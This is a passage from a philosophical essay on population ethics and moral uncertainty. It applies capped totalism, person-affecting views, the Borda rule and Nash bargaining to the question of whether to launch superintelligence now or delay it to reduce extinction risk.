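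Variable-value views have problems of their own. Greaves points out that they can imply that adding people with good but below-average lives is worse than adding fewer people with bad lives. Theodore Sider constructed a theory, Geometrism, on which adding good lives is always an improvement and which still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it gives more weight to the well-being of the better off, so it implies that transferring 40 units of well-being from someone at 100 to someone at 20 would make the world worse. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* argues that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on totalism or averagism.

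### How low must the cap be?

Suppose the cap applies only to future lives, and a life-year for a living person has the same value on both theories. In the running example, the one-year delay raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point and costs living people 1.86 × 10¹¹ life-years. With a credence of c in capped totalism, and the rest in the person-affecting view, launching now is better if

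K < 1.86 × 10¹¹ / (0.005 × c)

| Credence in capped totalism | Launch now is better than waiting a year if the cap is below | Present population living 100 years each | Time to reach the cap with 7 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ life-years | 4,700 times | 530,000 years |
| 10% | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 470 times | 53,000 years |
| 50% | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 93 times | 11,000 years |
| 100% | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 47 times | 5,300 years |

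A finite cap is therefore not enough to prevent swamping. The whole future in the example contains 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years, so a cap of 10¹⁶ life-years changes nothing. With a cap of 10¹⁵ and a 10% credence, the expected gain from waiting is still nearly three times the loss. If the cap is between 3.7 × 10¹⁴ and 5.4 × 10¹⁴, the one-year delay is the best of the three launch dates. Above that range, the 20-year delay is best.

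The smooth function gives almost the same answer at a 10% credence, because the future is about 19 times as large as K and has nearly its maximum value. At a 1% credence, K only has to be below 4.9 × 10¹⁵, because the curve begins to discount lives well before it approaches its limit.

More realistic or more hopeful assumptions about delay require a lower cap. If the death rate were 0.8% in the first year, the cap at a 10% credence would have to be below 3.4 × 10¹³ life-years, which is 43 times the total for the present population living 100 years each. If the death rate stayed at 2.5% but a year's delay lowered the risk by two percentage points, the multiple would be 14.

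### Losing most of the future for almost nothing

A cap this low has strange results in other choices. With a hard cap of 3.7 × 10¹⁴ life-years, a future of 53,000 years is worth as much as one of a million years, so losing almost 95% of the future doesn't count as a loss. The smooth function with the same K gives such losses some weight, but very little. Halving the million-year future removes 3.5 × 10¹⁵ life-years, which count for only 3 × 10¹⁰ under the function. Someone who accepted this function would halve humanity's future to give each living person four more years of life.

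Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on any particular formula. In their example, you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers you ten years with probability 0.999 instead, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

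There are three ways to respond to the devil:

- A timid theory rejects one of the trades, however much larger the new prize is, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- A reckless theory accepts them all, and would give up any certain benefit for a minute chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

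A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. Capping value avoids this but makes the theory timid.

Timidity can make a totalist more opposed to launching superintelligence. Suppose a permanent ban would guarantee the 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years of the running example, while a successful launch would let humanity settle space and make its future a thousand times larger. At a 10% risk of extinction, a totalist without a cap would launch, but one with a cap of 3.7 × 10¹⁴ life-years would choose the ban, because both futures reach the cap and only the ban is certain to do so. This holds even after counting the roughly 10¹³ life-years that living people would lose under the ban, since a 10% chance of losing the capped value is an expected loss nearly four times as large.

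Beckstead and Thomas also describe timid choices that are hard to defend, even if caution about extinction seems reasonable. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring the value of your life very close to the upper limit. One coin toss gives you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A bounded theory can rank the first toss higher, because it gives the extra second of misery more weight than all the extra happy years.

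Bounded theories don't even avoid all long shots. In one example, the historians of a utopia can't quite rule out that its glorious past was fabricated. If the past was glorious, the world's total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded theory could then favor an action that helps a few people only if the unlikely conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

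Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person who thinks an infinite reward is better than any finite one will prefer the slightest chance of it to any finite good. Such a person might spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value, even after becoming almost certain that it was impossible.

### Does the cap apply to suffering too?

In an essay from the series *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) find a limit on how bad things can be much less plausible than a limit on how good they can be. If a world full of misery were already close to the lower limit, it would be acceptable to add a vast amount of further misery for the sake of a few more happy lives.

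But if we cap happiness and not suffering, and add them up separately, a small share of suffering can outweigh everything good. With a cap of 3.7 × 10¹⁴ in the running example, survival would be worse than extinction if a little over 5% of future life-years were as bad as an ordinary year is good. With 10²⁴ future lives of 100 years each, that threshold falls to about four life-years in a trillion. Above the threshold, the capped theory would favour extinction, and the amount at stake would again grow without limit as the future grew.

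Subtracting suffering from happiness before applying the cap avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can then greatly change the value of an enormous world. If the misery in a million galaxies exactly cancelled the happiness in others, adding one flourishing solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into one close to the best possible.

### Lives in the past and on other planets

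A limit on the value of the whole universe makes our choices depend on people we can't affect. Suppose a hundred civilizations elsewhere each have a future as large as ours in the running example. Together they would have 7 × 10¹⁷ life-years, nearly 1,900 times the cap needed at a 10% credence. If that cap covered the whole universe, nothing anyone did on Earth could make the world better. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial because things had gone well in distant galaxies.

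If we raised the limit far above 7 × 10¹⁷, it would hardly affect the launch decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. If humanity's future is a tiny part of everything of value, doubling that future nearly doubles the value it adds, much as it would for a totalist. They conclude that a limit has a real effect only if it applies to the difference humanity makes. The running example's cap is of this kind, but using such a limit can mean preferring one gamble to another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

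Variable-value views also come close to straight lines when enough other lives exist. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call the people and animals who will exist at the same levels of well-being whatever we choose the background population. On averagism, if there are Z of them with average well-being c, adding n people at level w changes the average by

n(w − c) / (Z + n)

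When n is much smaller than Z, this is almost exactly n(w − c)/Z, so doubling the number of new people doubles the difference they make. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, averagism and variable-value views agree more and more closely with a critical-level view whose critical level is c.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate the background population from past animals. With at least 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and a tenth of them dying each year, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The 7 × 10¹³ future people in the running example are only about a ten-thousandth as many. Because most wild animals live short lives, they think the animals' average well-being is probably near zero, and perhaps slightly negative. An averagist who counts these animals should then choose nearly the same launch date as a totalist. So should a variable-value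 theorist, if the background population is large enough for their particular g. If the background population instead consists mostly of aliens with better lives than ours, both theorists could conclude that our descendants would make the world worse.

One could give animals less weight than people. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person and is typical of past mammals, the background population is still equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³. That is fewer than the future people in the example, so the approximation fails. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* considers only humans throughout history, because it isn't clear how to include animals.

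Counting only humans doesn't necessarily help living people. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, according to Tarsney and Thomas. Suppose everyone's life has about the same value and g follows the smooth curve with a ceiling of 10¹² people. Survival is then worth about 1/80 as much as on totalism, but an extra year for a living person is also worth less, about 1/70 as much, because it raises the average of everyone who ever lives by very little. Since both stakes shrink by similar factors, the gain from a one-year delay is still more than a hundred times the loss. A hard cap on future lives, by contrast, leaves living people's years at full value.

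A defender of these views could ignore everyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we would then be trying to improve only our part of the world, even when this made the whole world worse. Two people who share this aim could also work against each other. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, someone creates a person with a slightly bad life only because that person's existence will change which choice a later averagist makes, although both would have preferred a different combination of choices.

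### Some credence in an uncapped theory

Someone can find a cap plausible without being sure of it. Suppose a person with a 10% credence in totalism puts 9% in a version capped at only 10¹³ life-years and 1% in the uncapped version, and gives a living person's life-year the same value on every theory. In the running example, the capped version adds 4.5 × 10⁹ life-years to the case for a one-year delay. The uncapped version adds 3.5 × 10¹¹, which is more than living people lose. The delay still has the higher expected value, and would until credence in the uncapped version fell to about 0.5%, roughly the original break-even credence.

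Baker argues that the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness faces this problem if any moral theory under consideration is unbounded. One reply is that rational people must have bounded preferences, so moral theories should be bounded too. Baker answers that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last. Even someone who disagreed could hardly be certain enough to rule out every unbounded theory.

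Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without a common scale. Suppose every theory a person finds at all credible ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the person. Suppose also that whenever all those theories agree that one option is at least as good as another, the person agrees too, and prefers it if any of the theories does. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the person's utility function must be

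α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each u is one theory's utility function and each α is a positive number. If some theory's utility has no upper limit, the sum normally has none either, so the person must be reckless. The theorem doesn't say how large each α is, however. With a small enough weight on totalism, a future of 7 × 10¹³ people might not decide the launch date, though some larger future would.

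The size of those weights again depends on how we scale the theories. If we treat humanity's survival as equally good on the capped and uncapped versions of totalism, then with a cap of 10¹³, the person with a 10% credence should launch now. But this scaling makes a life-year worth only 1/700 as much on the uncapped version as on the capped one, even though the two versions agree about all choices that affect only living people.

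Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a scale that sets the gap between extinction and the best achievable future equal on every theory. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this scale, anyone who learned this should have given unbounded theories less than a billionth of their previous weight in choices with effects of a known size. It is absurd to take unbounded theories less seriously because the future could contain more of value.

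They find two other approaches more plausible. One is equal variance, which Baker rejects because it makes the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. The other compares theories in pairs. A theory that limits only the value of happiness agrees with an unbounded theory about how bad suffering is. It also agrees about how good happiness is with a theory that limits the value of both happiness and suffering. It can therefore link the other two theories and put all three on one scale.

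The choice between these methods can reverse the recommendation. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide credence equally among the three theories and compare two options:

| | Near-best future | Very good future in our solar system | Extinction | Terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Riskier option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Making the gap in value between extinction and the best future equal across theories strongly favours the safer option. Giving the theories equal variance favours it slightly, and comparing them in pairs strongly favours the riskier option. Unbounded theories can therefore favour taking a risk when the reward is a much larger or better future. In the running example, they favour delay because the only possible reward is the same million years on Earth.

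Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that more is at stake on unbounded theories when we compare futures that are better than extinction. They also mention the objection that someone who accepted an unbounded theory before knowing what the universe was like would want it to have most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours. If we honoured that preference, we would give unbounded theories very little influence here.

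### Is a cap ad hoc?

None of the independent reasons for a limit supports one as low as 3.7 × 10¹⁴ life-years. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ would deal with the St Petersburg gamble, and any finite ceiling on g avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Hurka's idea that extra people matter less in a large population doesn't specify how large the population must be.

Intuitions about very good futures suggest a lower limit, but one still much too high to prevent swamping. Many people would rather have a guaranteed utopia in our solar system than a 0.001% chance of something vastly larger and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Suppose, therefore, that the utopia has half of all possible value. If it contained the 10²⁷ lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for a settled solar system, the limit would be far above any value in the running example, and the one-year delay would still be the better option.

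The cap needed to prevent swamping also depends on a person's credence in capped totalism, and is 50 times higher at a credence of 1% than at 50%. But how good the future would be can't depend on how confident someone is in totalism. A person who adjusted the cap whenever their credence changed would be choosing a theory of value to fit a launch date they had already chosen.

Philosophers often reject theories for their implausible results, and this can be reasonable. Someone may be more confident that living people shouldn't lose 23 years each than that value has no limit. But the same implausible result could count against averaging instead. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that we can sometimes rationally set aside. A person whose only objection is to swamping has more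 reason to doubt the averaging rule than to adopt a low cap, since the cap would also commit them to halving humanity's future to give each living person four extra years.

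## What if a person-affecting theory cannot be given numbers?

Averaging, rescaling and capping all require each theory to assign a number to each option. The simple person-affecting view does this, but Greaves writes that such a view has few serious defenders, if any. One of her examples compares two possible populations of equal size. Everyone in the first has a blissful life, and everyone in the second has a hellish one. If none of these people has been born yet, the simple view implies that the two outcomes are equally good.

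In other person-affecting theories, how well future people live matters, but creating happy people is not an improvement. Many of these theories have no value function, meaning no rule that gives every outcome a single number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

### Three outcomes that no numbers fit

Suppose that in outcome A nobody is added to the world, in B a group of extra people live at a well-being of 50, and in C the same extra people live at 90. Everyone else is equally well off in all three. If adding happy people is neutral, it seems that A is exactly as good as B, and also exactly as good as C. Any value function v would then need

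v(A) = v(B) and v(A) = v(C)

and so v(B) = v(C). But C is better than B, because the same people exist in both and are better off in C. Greaves credits this argument to the philosopher John Broome.

One response is to say that A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This removes the contradiction but doesn't bring back the value function, because any two numbers can be compared. David Heyd defends a theory on which two outcomes are incomparable if even one person exists in only one of them. On Ralf Bader's version, they are incomparable only if they contain different numbers of people. Greaves objects that, on such theories, adding one person would not make the world worse even if it turned everyone else's life from bliss to hell.

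Another possibility is that the ranking goes round in a circle, as in an example from Thomas.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 100 | – | – |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

"Equal" seems preferable to "Adam alone", since it benefits Adam and the two new people have good lives. "Unequal" seems preferable to "Equal", since the same three people have 345 units in total instead of 315. But if we have no duty to create Eve and Cain, "Adam alone" is preferable to "Unequal", because it is better for Adam. These preferences form a cycle, so we cannot assign numbers to the three outcomes that give the preferred outcome the higher number in every pair.

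Larry Temkin thinks that some moral ideals are "essentially comparative". Greaves reports that Temkin often presents his view as one on which "better than" is not transitive. Thomas keeps "better than" transitive and gives up transitivity only for what we ought to choose.

### Launch dates change who is born

These puzzles bear on AI because its launch date affects nearly everyone's life, including when couples have children. A child conceived a month later is a different child, so after a few generations, an immediate launch and a delayed one would lead to almost entirely different people existing.

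Suppose we can create Eve with a well-being of 1 or a different person with a well-being of 10. On what Thomas calls narrow views, we may do either, because neither person would have been better off under the other option. On wide views, we ought to create the person who would be better off, just as we ought to create Eve with 10 rather than 1 if those were the options.

Thomas isn't sure which is right. Many people find the wide answer attractive, but he mentions David Boonin's counterexample that it doesn't seem wrong to create a horse with a fairly good life for a horse, even if we could have created a human with a better life.

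If one launch date led to a mediocre future and another to a splendid one, with the same number of people but different people in each, a narrow view would give us no reason to prefer the splendid one. Some narrow views count lives that are worse than nothing as bad, so they can still give us reason to avoid a hellish future. Heyd's theory can't rank even a blissful future above a hellish one if different people live in each.

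On a wide view, the stakes can be enormous. In the running example, an immediate launch leads to an expected 6.3 × 10¹⁵ future life-years. If a one-year delay made those years better by just 1 part in 34,000 on average, the improvement would matter as much on a wide view as everything living people lose by waiting, even if the view gives no weight to preventing extinction. The far future can therefore swamp the present under a person-affecting theory as well as under totalism, provided that the delay improves later people's lives.

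### Scoring options by the harm they leave

One way to get numbers back is to let them depend on the menu, the list of available options. On the Harm Minimization View, the harm to a person in an option is

(the most well-being the person could have had on any available option) − (the well-being the person gets)

with non-existence counted as zero. We add up the harms to everyone who exists in the option and choose the option with the smallest total.

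This deals with A, B and C. If only A and B are available, both score zero and we may choose either. If C is available too, each extra person in B has a complaint of 40, because they could have had 90, while A and C score zero.

Menu-dependence also has odd effects. In an example Thomas takes from Jacob Ross, there are three options: Adam lives alone with welfare 10, Adam and Eve both live with welfare 20, or Adam suffers at −200 while Eve lives at 100. The second option is better than either of the others when only those two are available. But when all three are available, Eve's good life in the second option counts as a serious harm of 80, because she could have had 100 in the terrible third option, which nobody would choose. The view therefore selects Adam alone at 10, where the harm is only 10.

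This problem doesn't arise for people alive today. They exist whichever launch date we choose, so the harm to each person is a fixed best result minus the result they get. A one-year delay therefore harms them exactly as much as it does on the simple view, even if we add more possible launch dates.

But the stake is no longer small once we include future people. A person with a bad life has a complaint about existing, and creating people with good lives does not offset that complaint. Thomas points out that the view therefore forbids creating two people with welfare 10 and one with welfare −1. If we extend the view to risk by minimizing expected harm, it even forbids creating someone who will have welfare −1 if a tossed coin lands on its edge and welfare 100 otherwise.

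In the running example, a delay makes humanity more likely to survive, and so makes bad future lives more likely. If about 0.5% of future life-years were as bad as an ordinary year is good, this harm would equal the whole loss to living people. With 10²⁴ future lives of a century each, four such life-years in ten trillion would be enough. This harm grows with the number of future life-years, and it counts in favour of extinction.

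### Good lives that cancel but don't outweigh

Thomas tries to keep the idea that we needn't create happy people without making extinction so attractive. He proposes that good lives can offset opposing reasons, reducing them to zero if there are enough good lives, but can never reverse them. He develops hard and soft views, which differ over whether new good lives can make up for a loss to people who exist anyway. Suppose Adam could live alone at welfare level 10, or at 9 alongside Eve and Cain, who would also live at 9. On a hard view we must choose Adam alone, but on a soft view we may choose either. Each kind of view can be narrow or wide, so there are four theories.

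On the narrow, soft view, the strength of the reasons for choosing one option over another is

[(difference for people who exist either way) + (difference in bad lives)] offset by (difference in good lives)

On the narrow, hard view, good lives can offset only the difference in bad lives.

The next table gives the value, under each theory, of launching now instead of waiting a year, in expected life-years. A positive number favours launching now. A bad year counts as minus one ordinary year. The delay doesn't change the average quality of future lives, so wide and narrow versions of a theory give the same result.

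| Share of future life-years that are bad | None | 1% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm Minimization View | +1.9 × 10¹¹ | +5.4 × 10¹¹ | +2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Hard views | +1.9 × 10¹¹ | +1.9 × 10¹¹ | +7.2 × 10¹² |
| Soft views | 0 | 0 | +7.2 × 10¹² |
| Totalism | −3.5 × 10¹³ | −3.4 × 10¹³ | +7.2 × 10¹² |

If future lives are good on balance, the stake on a hard view is the same as on the simple view. Thomas's theories agree with totalism about choices in which the same people exist whatever we do, so a living person's life-year can again be the common unit. The break-even credence in totalism for a one-year delay is still 0.53%.

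Soft views offer even less resistance. Both dates are permissible on them, so like any indifferent theory they have no influence on the average.

Cycles don't protect living people either. For choices among three or more options, Thomas uses Markus Schulze's method from voting theory. The method links options in chains, where each link is a reason to prefer the next option to the one before, and a chain is as strong as its weakest link. An option is impermissible if a chain from it to another option is stronger than every chain back. In the case of Adam, Eve and Cain, the hard view gives a reason of strength 30 to prefer "Unequal" to "Equal", while the only chain back, through "Adam alone", has strength 5. "Equal" is therefore impermissible, and the other two options are permissible.

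We could include totalism by averaging the two theories' strength of reasons for each pair of options, weighted by credence, and then applying the same method. Totalism favours "Unequal" over "Adam alone" by 245 units, and the hard view favours "Adam alone" by 5. A credence of just over 2% in totalism therefore breaks the cycle and makes "Unequal" the best of the three.

In Thomas's own test case, his four theories distinguish between preventing extinction and improving the future. The present course will probably lead to a great future but might lead to extinction or to a drab future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and some are bad. We can remove either danger with the same sacrifice from living people. All four theories reject the present course when both remedies are available, and all permit replacing the drab future with a great one. Only the soft views permit preventing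 extinction instead, and Thomas thinks it would be hard to construct a version of the case in which any of the four required it.

### Theories that only rank

Some theories rank options without implying how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. They say that on Kant's view murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. A person-affecting theorist could similarly hold that living people's claims make an early launch better than a late one, but deny that there is any fact about how much better.

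For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, another voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

The rule works best when several theories partly agree. In one example, a judge named Julia is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but an acquittal will cause a deadly riot.

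| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Following the most probable theory would mean convicting an innocent man. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which no theory ranks last.

Now suppose that both the person-affecting view and totalism merely rank the three launch dates in the running example.

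| Launch | Person-affecting score | Totalist score | Total at 10% credence in totalism | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | +2 | −2 | **+1.6** | −0.4 |
| After 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 20 years | −2 | +2 | −1.6 | **+0.4** |

The two theories rank the dates in opposite orders, so each date's totalist score is its person-affecting score with the sign reversed. With a credence of c in totalism, a date's total score is (1 − 2c) times its person-affecting score. The rule therefore follows the person-affecting ranking if c is below 50% and the totalist ranking if c is above 50%. At 50%, all three dates tie. The one-year delay is never uniquely best, and no other compromise date would be either, even if every day between now and 20 years from now were listed as an option.

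An even split might seem to be exactly when we should compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would be a kind of risk aversion, and that they see no reason to build it in here when they don't build it into expected choiceworthiness. But their reply doesn't fully answer the worry. A one-year delay might harm living people very little and protect the future a great deal. Someone who cared about both would then choose the delay because the benefit is so much larger than the harm, without being averse to risk. The Borda rule can't take this into account because the theories in question don't provide sizes for benefits and harms.

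A compromise can win if a third theory supports it. Suppose we give 45% credence to the person-affecting ranking, 40% to the totalist one and 15% to a theory that counts living people's concern for their descendants. This third theory ranks the one-year delay first, launching now second and the 20-year delay last. The one-year delay then scores 0.3, launching now 0.1 and the 20-year delay −0.4.

The size of the future has no effect on any of these scores, so swamping can't happen. But the result can still depend on which options are included. Adding a launch that is certain to kill everyone leaves the credence in totalism needed for a 20-year delay at 50%, because both theories rank that launch last. Suppose instead that developers could also launch now a little carelessly, with a 10.5% risk rather than 10%. Living people would prefer this to waiting a year, while a totalist would rank it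 last. Adding this option raises the credence needed to 60%, although both theories agree that a careful launch now is better than a careless one.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule to methods that always elect an option that beats every other in pairwise contests. They think becoming more confident in a theory should never make the outcome worse by that theory's ranking, and all the pairwise methods can violate this condition. In one case, when a military commander raises her credence in a theory from 1/16 to 1/4, several of these methods, including Schulze's, switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. This objection counts against using Schulze's method to combine theories, but not against Thomas's use of it to resolve cycles within a single theory.

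### Combining rankings with numbers

MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule when both theories can be given numbers, because it discards what the theories imply about how much better one option is than another. But most people who are unsure about population ethics will have some credence in totalism, which can be given numbers, and some in theories that can't.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the Borda rule has a further advantage here, because it allows a "one-step" procedure that deals with all the theories together. Borda scores are numbers, so we can rescale them to have the same variance as a numerical theory's values, as we do with other theories that share no scale.

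Suppose, in the running example, that totalism still has numerical values but the person-affecting theory only ranks the dates. The rescaled scores are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for the person-affecting theory and −0.79, −0.62 and +1.41 for totalism. Launching now is best if credence in totalism is below about 53%, and a 20-year delay is best above that.

When both theories had numbers and equal variance, a one-year delay became the best option at 41%, but here it is never the best. A ranking makes the first year of delay look as bad for living people as the next 19 combined. A person-affecting theorist who refuses to put a size on these losses therefore opposes even a short delay more strongly than one who measures them.

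### Does incomparability spread?

For a theory with gaps in its ranking, MacAskill and colleagues consider assigning numbers in every way that fits the comparisons the theory does make. One option is then better overall only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every such assignment.

This works fairly well if the gaps are small. Someone might be unable to compare becoming an excellent clarinettist with becoming an excellent philosopher, but still rank an outstanding career as a clarinettist above a mediocre one as a philosopher. We can then usually, but not always, reach an overall verdict.

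The problem is worse when a theory has larger gaps in what it can compare. Suppose a person is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 0.01% to a theory on which benefits to different people can never be compared. She can save a hundred lives or cure somebody else's headache. The second theory treats these options as incomparable, so one permitted way of assigning numbers gives curing the headache a value of a trillion. Her 0.01% credence is then enough to prevent any verdict, even though utilitarianism strongly favours saving the lives.

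Heyd's theory would have the same effect on the launch decision. Each launch date leads to different people existing, so under the theory all the dates are incomparable. Even the slightest credence in the theory would therefore make it impossible to say whether we should launch now or wait.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that we have no reason to let the filled-in numbers be arbitrarily large compared with those of other theories. If so few outcomes are comparable within the theory, we should not assume that the theory is comparable with utilitarianism either. They therefore give each way of filling the gaps the same variance as the utilitarian values, so a credence of 0.01% carries only 0.01% of the weight.

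With two launch dates and equal variance for every theory, the incomparable theory can shift the result by at most the credence given to it, so it can remove the overall verdict only when the other theories nearly balance. If someone has 60% credence in the person-affecting view, 30% in totalism and 10% in Heyd's theory, launching now leads by 0.3, and Heyd's theory can change this by at most 0.1 either way. If the credences are 48%, 42% and 10%, the lead is only 0.06, so there is no overall verdict.

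This solution is less clear if the person-affecting view and totalism share a common scale, because their variances differ enormously. Suppose someone has 10% credence in totalism, 80% in the simple person-affecting view and 10% in Heyd's theory. The first two together favour a one-year delay by 3.3 × 10¹² life-years. If we match the spread of Heyd's theory to that of the person-affecting view, it can shift the result by about 2 × 10¹⁰, which hardly matters. If we match it to totalism, the shift can be 3.5 × 10¹², just enough to leave the choice undecided. The headache example contains only one numerical theory, so we can't use it to decide which to match.

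### Does leaving theories out favour totalism?

It is simpler to leave theories that cannot be given numbers out of the average, as Greaves and Ord do in their theorem about large populations. This has the same effect as assuming that those theories rank the options equally, which is accurate for a soft view but not for a hard one.

Suppose someone has 0.4% credence in totalism, 39.6% in the simple person-affecting view and 60% in a hard view with cycles. If we drop the hard view, the ratio of totalism to the simple view is 1 to 99, and a one-year delay has the higher expected value. If we include the hard view with the stake it has in this choice, the ratio of totalism to the other two views combined is 1 to 249, and launching now is better. Dropping the hard view does favour totalism, and here it changes which option is better.

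On a common scale, the bias from leaving out such a theory matters only when credence in totalism is very low, because the break-even credence stays at 0.53% even if all remaining credence goes to theories that favour launching now as strongly as the simple view does. Under equal variance, the bias can be much larger. With 10% credence in totalism, 5% in the simple view and 85% in a theory that only ranks launching now above waiting, leaving out the last theory means that totalism outweighs the simple view by two to one and determines the decision.

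The bias can also favour launching now. If a year's delay would improve future lives by 0.1% on average, a wide view favours waiting by about 6 × 10¹² life-years. Someone with 90% credence in that view and 10% in the simple one should wait, even with no credence in totalism. If they left out the wide view because it produces cycles, they would launch now.

Tarsney offers a better way to decide what to include by appealing to the content of theories. He uses "content" to mean both the values that theories assign and the deeper claims that explain those values. He treats whether theories are structurally compatible as a separate question from whether they share a scale.

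On this approach, we don't exclude a theory or reduce it to a ranking just because it lacks a value function. Thomas's hard views can produce cycles, but they still measure benefits to living people in the same way as totalism, so we can keep those measurements. Heyd's theory doesn't compare the launch dates, so any number we assign to them comes from us, not from the theory. A theory that only ranks the dates is an intermediate case. It ranks launching now above waiting, but a Borda score also implies that a one-year delay is exactly halfway between launching now and waiting 20 years, which the theory's defenders never claimed.

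## Do methods without a common scale avoid swamping?

Some methods need no exchange rate between value on totalism and value on the person-affecting view. A decision-maker can follow the theory they find most probable, or imagine representatives of the theories bargaining or voting in a parliament. Under these methods, a tiny credence in totalism can't determine the launch date merely because the future is large. But if the representatives can make deals, those of totalism may win a delay even when credence in totalism is far below 50%.

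### Following the most probable theory

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) defends My Favorite Theory. Under this theory, people in the running example should launch now if they find the person-affecting view more probable than totalism, and wait 20 years if they find totalism more probable. The number of people who could live in the future, whether 7 × 10¹³ or 10²⁴, makes no difference.

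My Favorite Theory avoids swamping by ignoring stakes. Someone with a 51% credence in the person-affecting view would have to launch now even if living people lost almost nothing by waiting. The same is true under equal say when there are two launch dates.

The advice also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the person-affecting view and 60% in totalism, split equally among three versions that disagree about how much animals matter. The person-affecting view is then their most probable single theory, so the advice is to launch now, even though they are 60% sure that waiting is better.

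Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if the person is certain they will never face a choice on which the two differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves everyone with very little credence in their favourite theory. In their example, Tracy is 98% sure of prioritarianism but doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions. Her other 2% is in utilitarianism, which is now her favourite theory, so she must follow it even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 versions.

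Tracy could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible. That solves her problem when there are only three launch dates. But if she could launch on any day, each version of a theory might permit only its own best day, and the counting problem would return.

A theory with very little credence can also decide the matter when the most credible theory permits every option. Gustafsson and Torpman then pass the choice to the next most credible theory that rules some out. Someone with 99% credence in a soft person-affecting view, on which every launch date is permissible, might have 0.6% in totalism and 0.4% in the simple person-affecting view. Totalism would then decide, and they would have to wait 20 years. It decides because it is more probable than the simple person-affecting view, not because more is at stake.

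*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that gets similar results while keeping the common scale. It replaces the average with a median weighted by credence. With only two theories, the median is the value on the theory with more than half the credence, so this rule also favors launching now at a 10% credence in totalism.

### Bargaining between theories

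In a bargain, each theory has an imaginary representative who wants whatever is best according to that theory. The representatives look for an option that improves on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they can't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. With a credence of c in totalism, it selects the option with the largest value of

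(u₁ − d₁)^(1 − c) × (u₂ − d₂)^c

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the person-affecting view and on totalism, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point. This is the Nash product, weighted by credence. Taking logarithms gives the same ranking:

(1 − c) log(u₁ − d₁) + c log(u₂ − d₂)

If we multiply every totalist value by 1,000, the second term rises by c log 1,000 for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to every value also changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we subtract d₂.

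Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example in which this matters. Jane divides her credence equally between totalism and anti-natalism and wants to give away her savings. If she gives shares f, g and m to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and a malaria charity respectively, the gift is worth 10f − 10g + 3m on totalism and −10f + 10g + 3m on anti-natalism. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its preferred charity, the gifts cancel out and are worth 0 on both theories. If the representatives agree to give everything to the malaria charity, the gift is worth 3 on both, and no other division has a higher Nash product.

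Averaging also selects the malaria charity. But if we multiply all the totalist values by ten, averaging sends everything to the fertility charity, while the bargain doesn't change.

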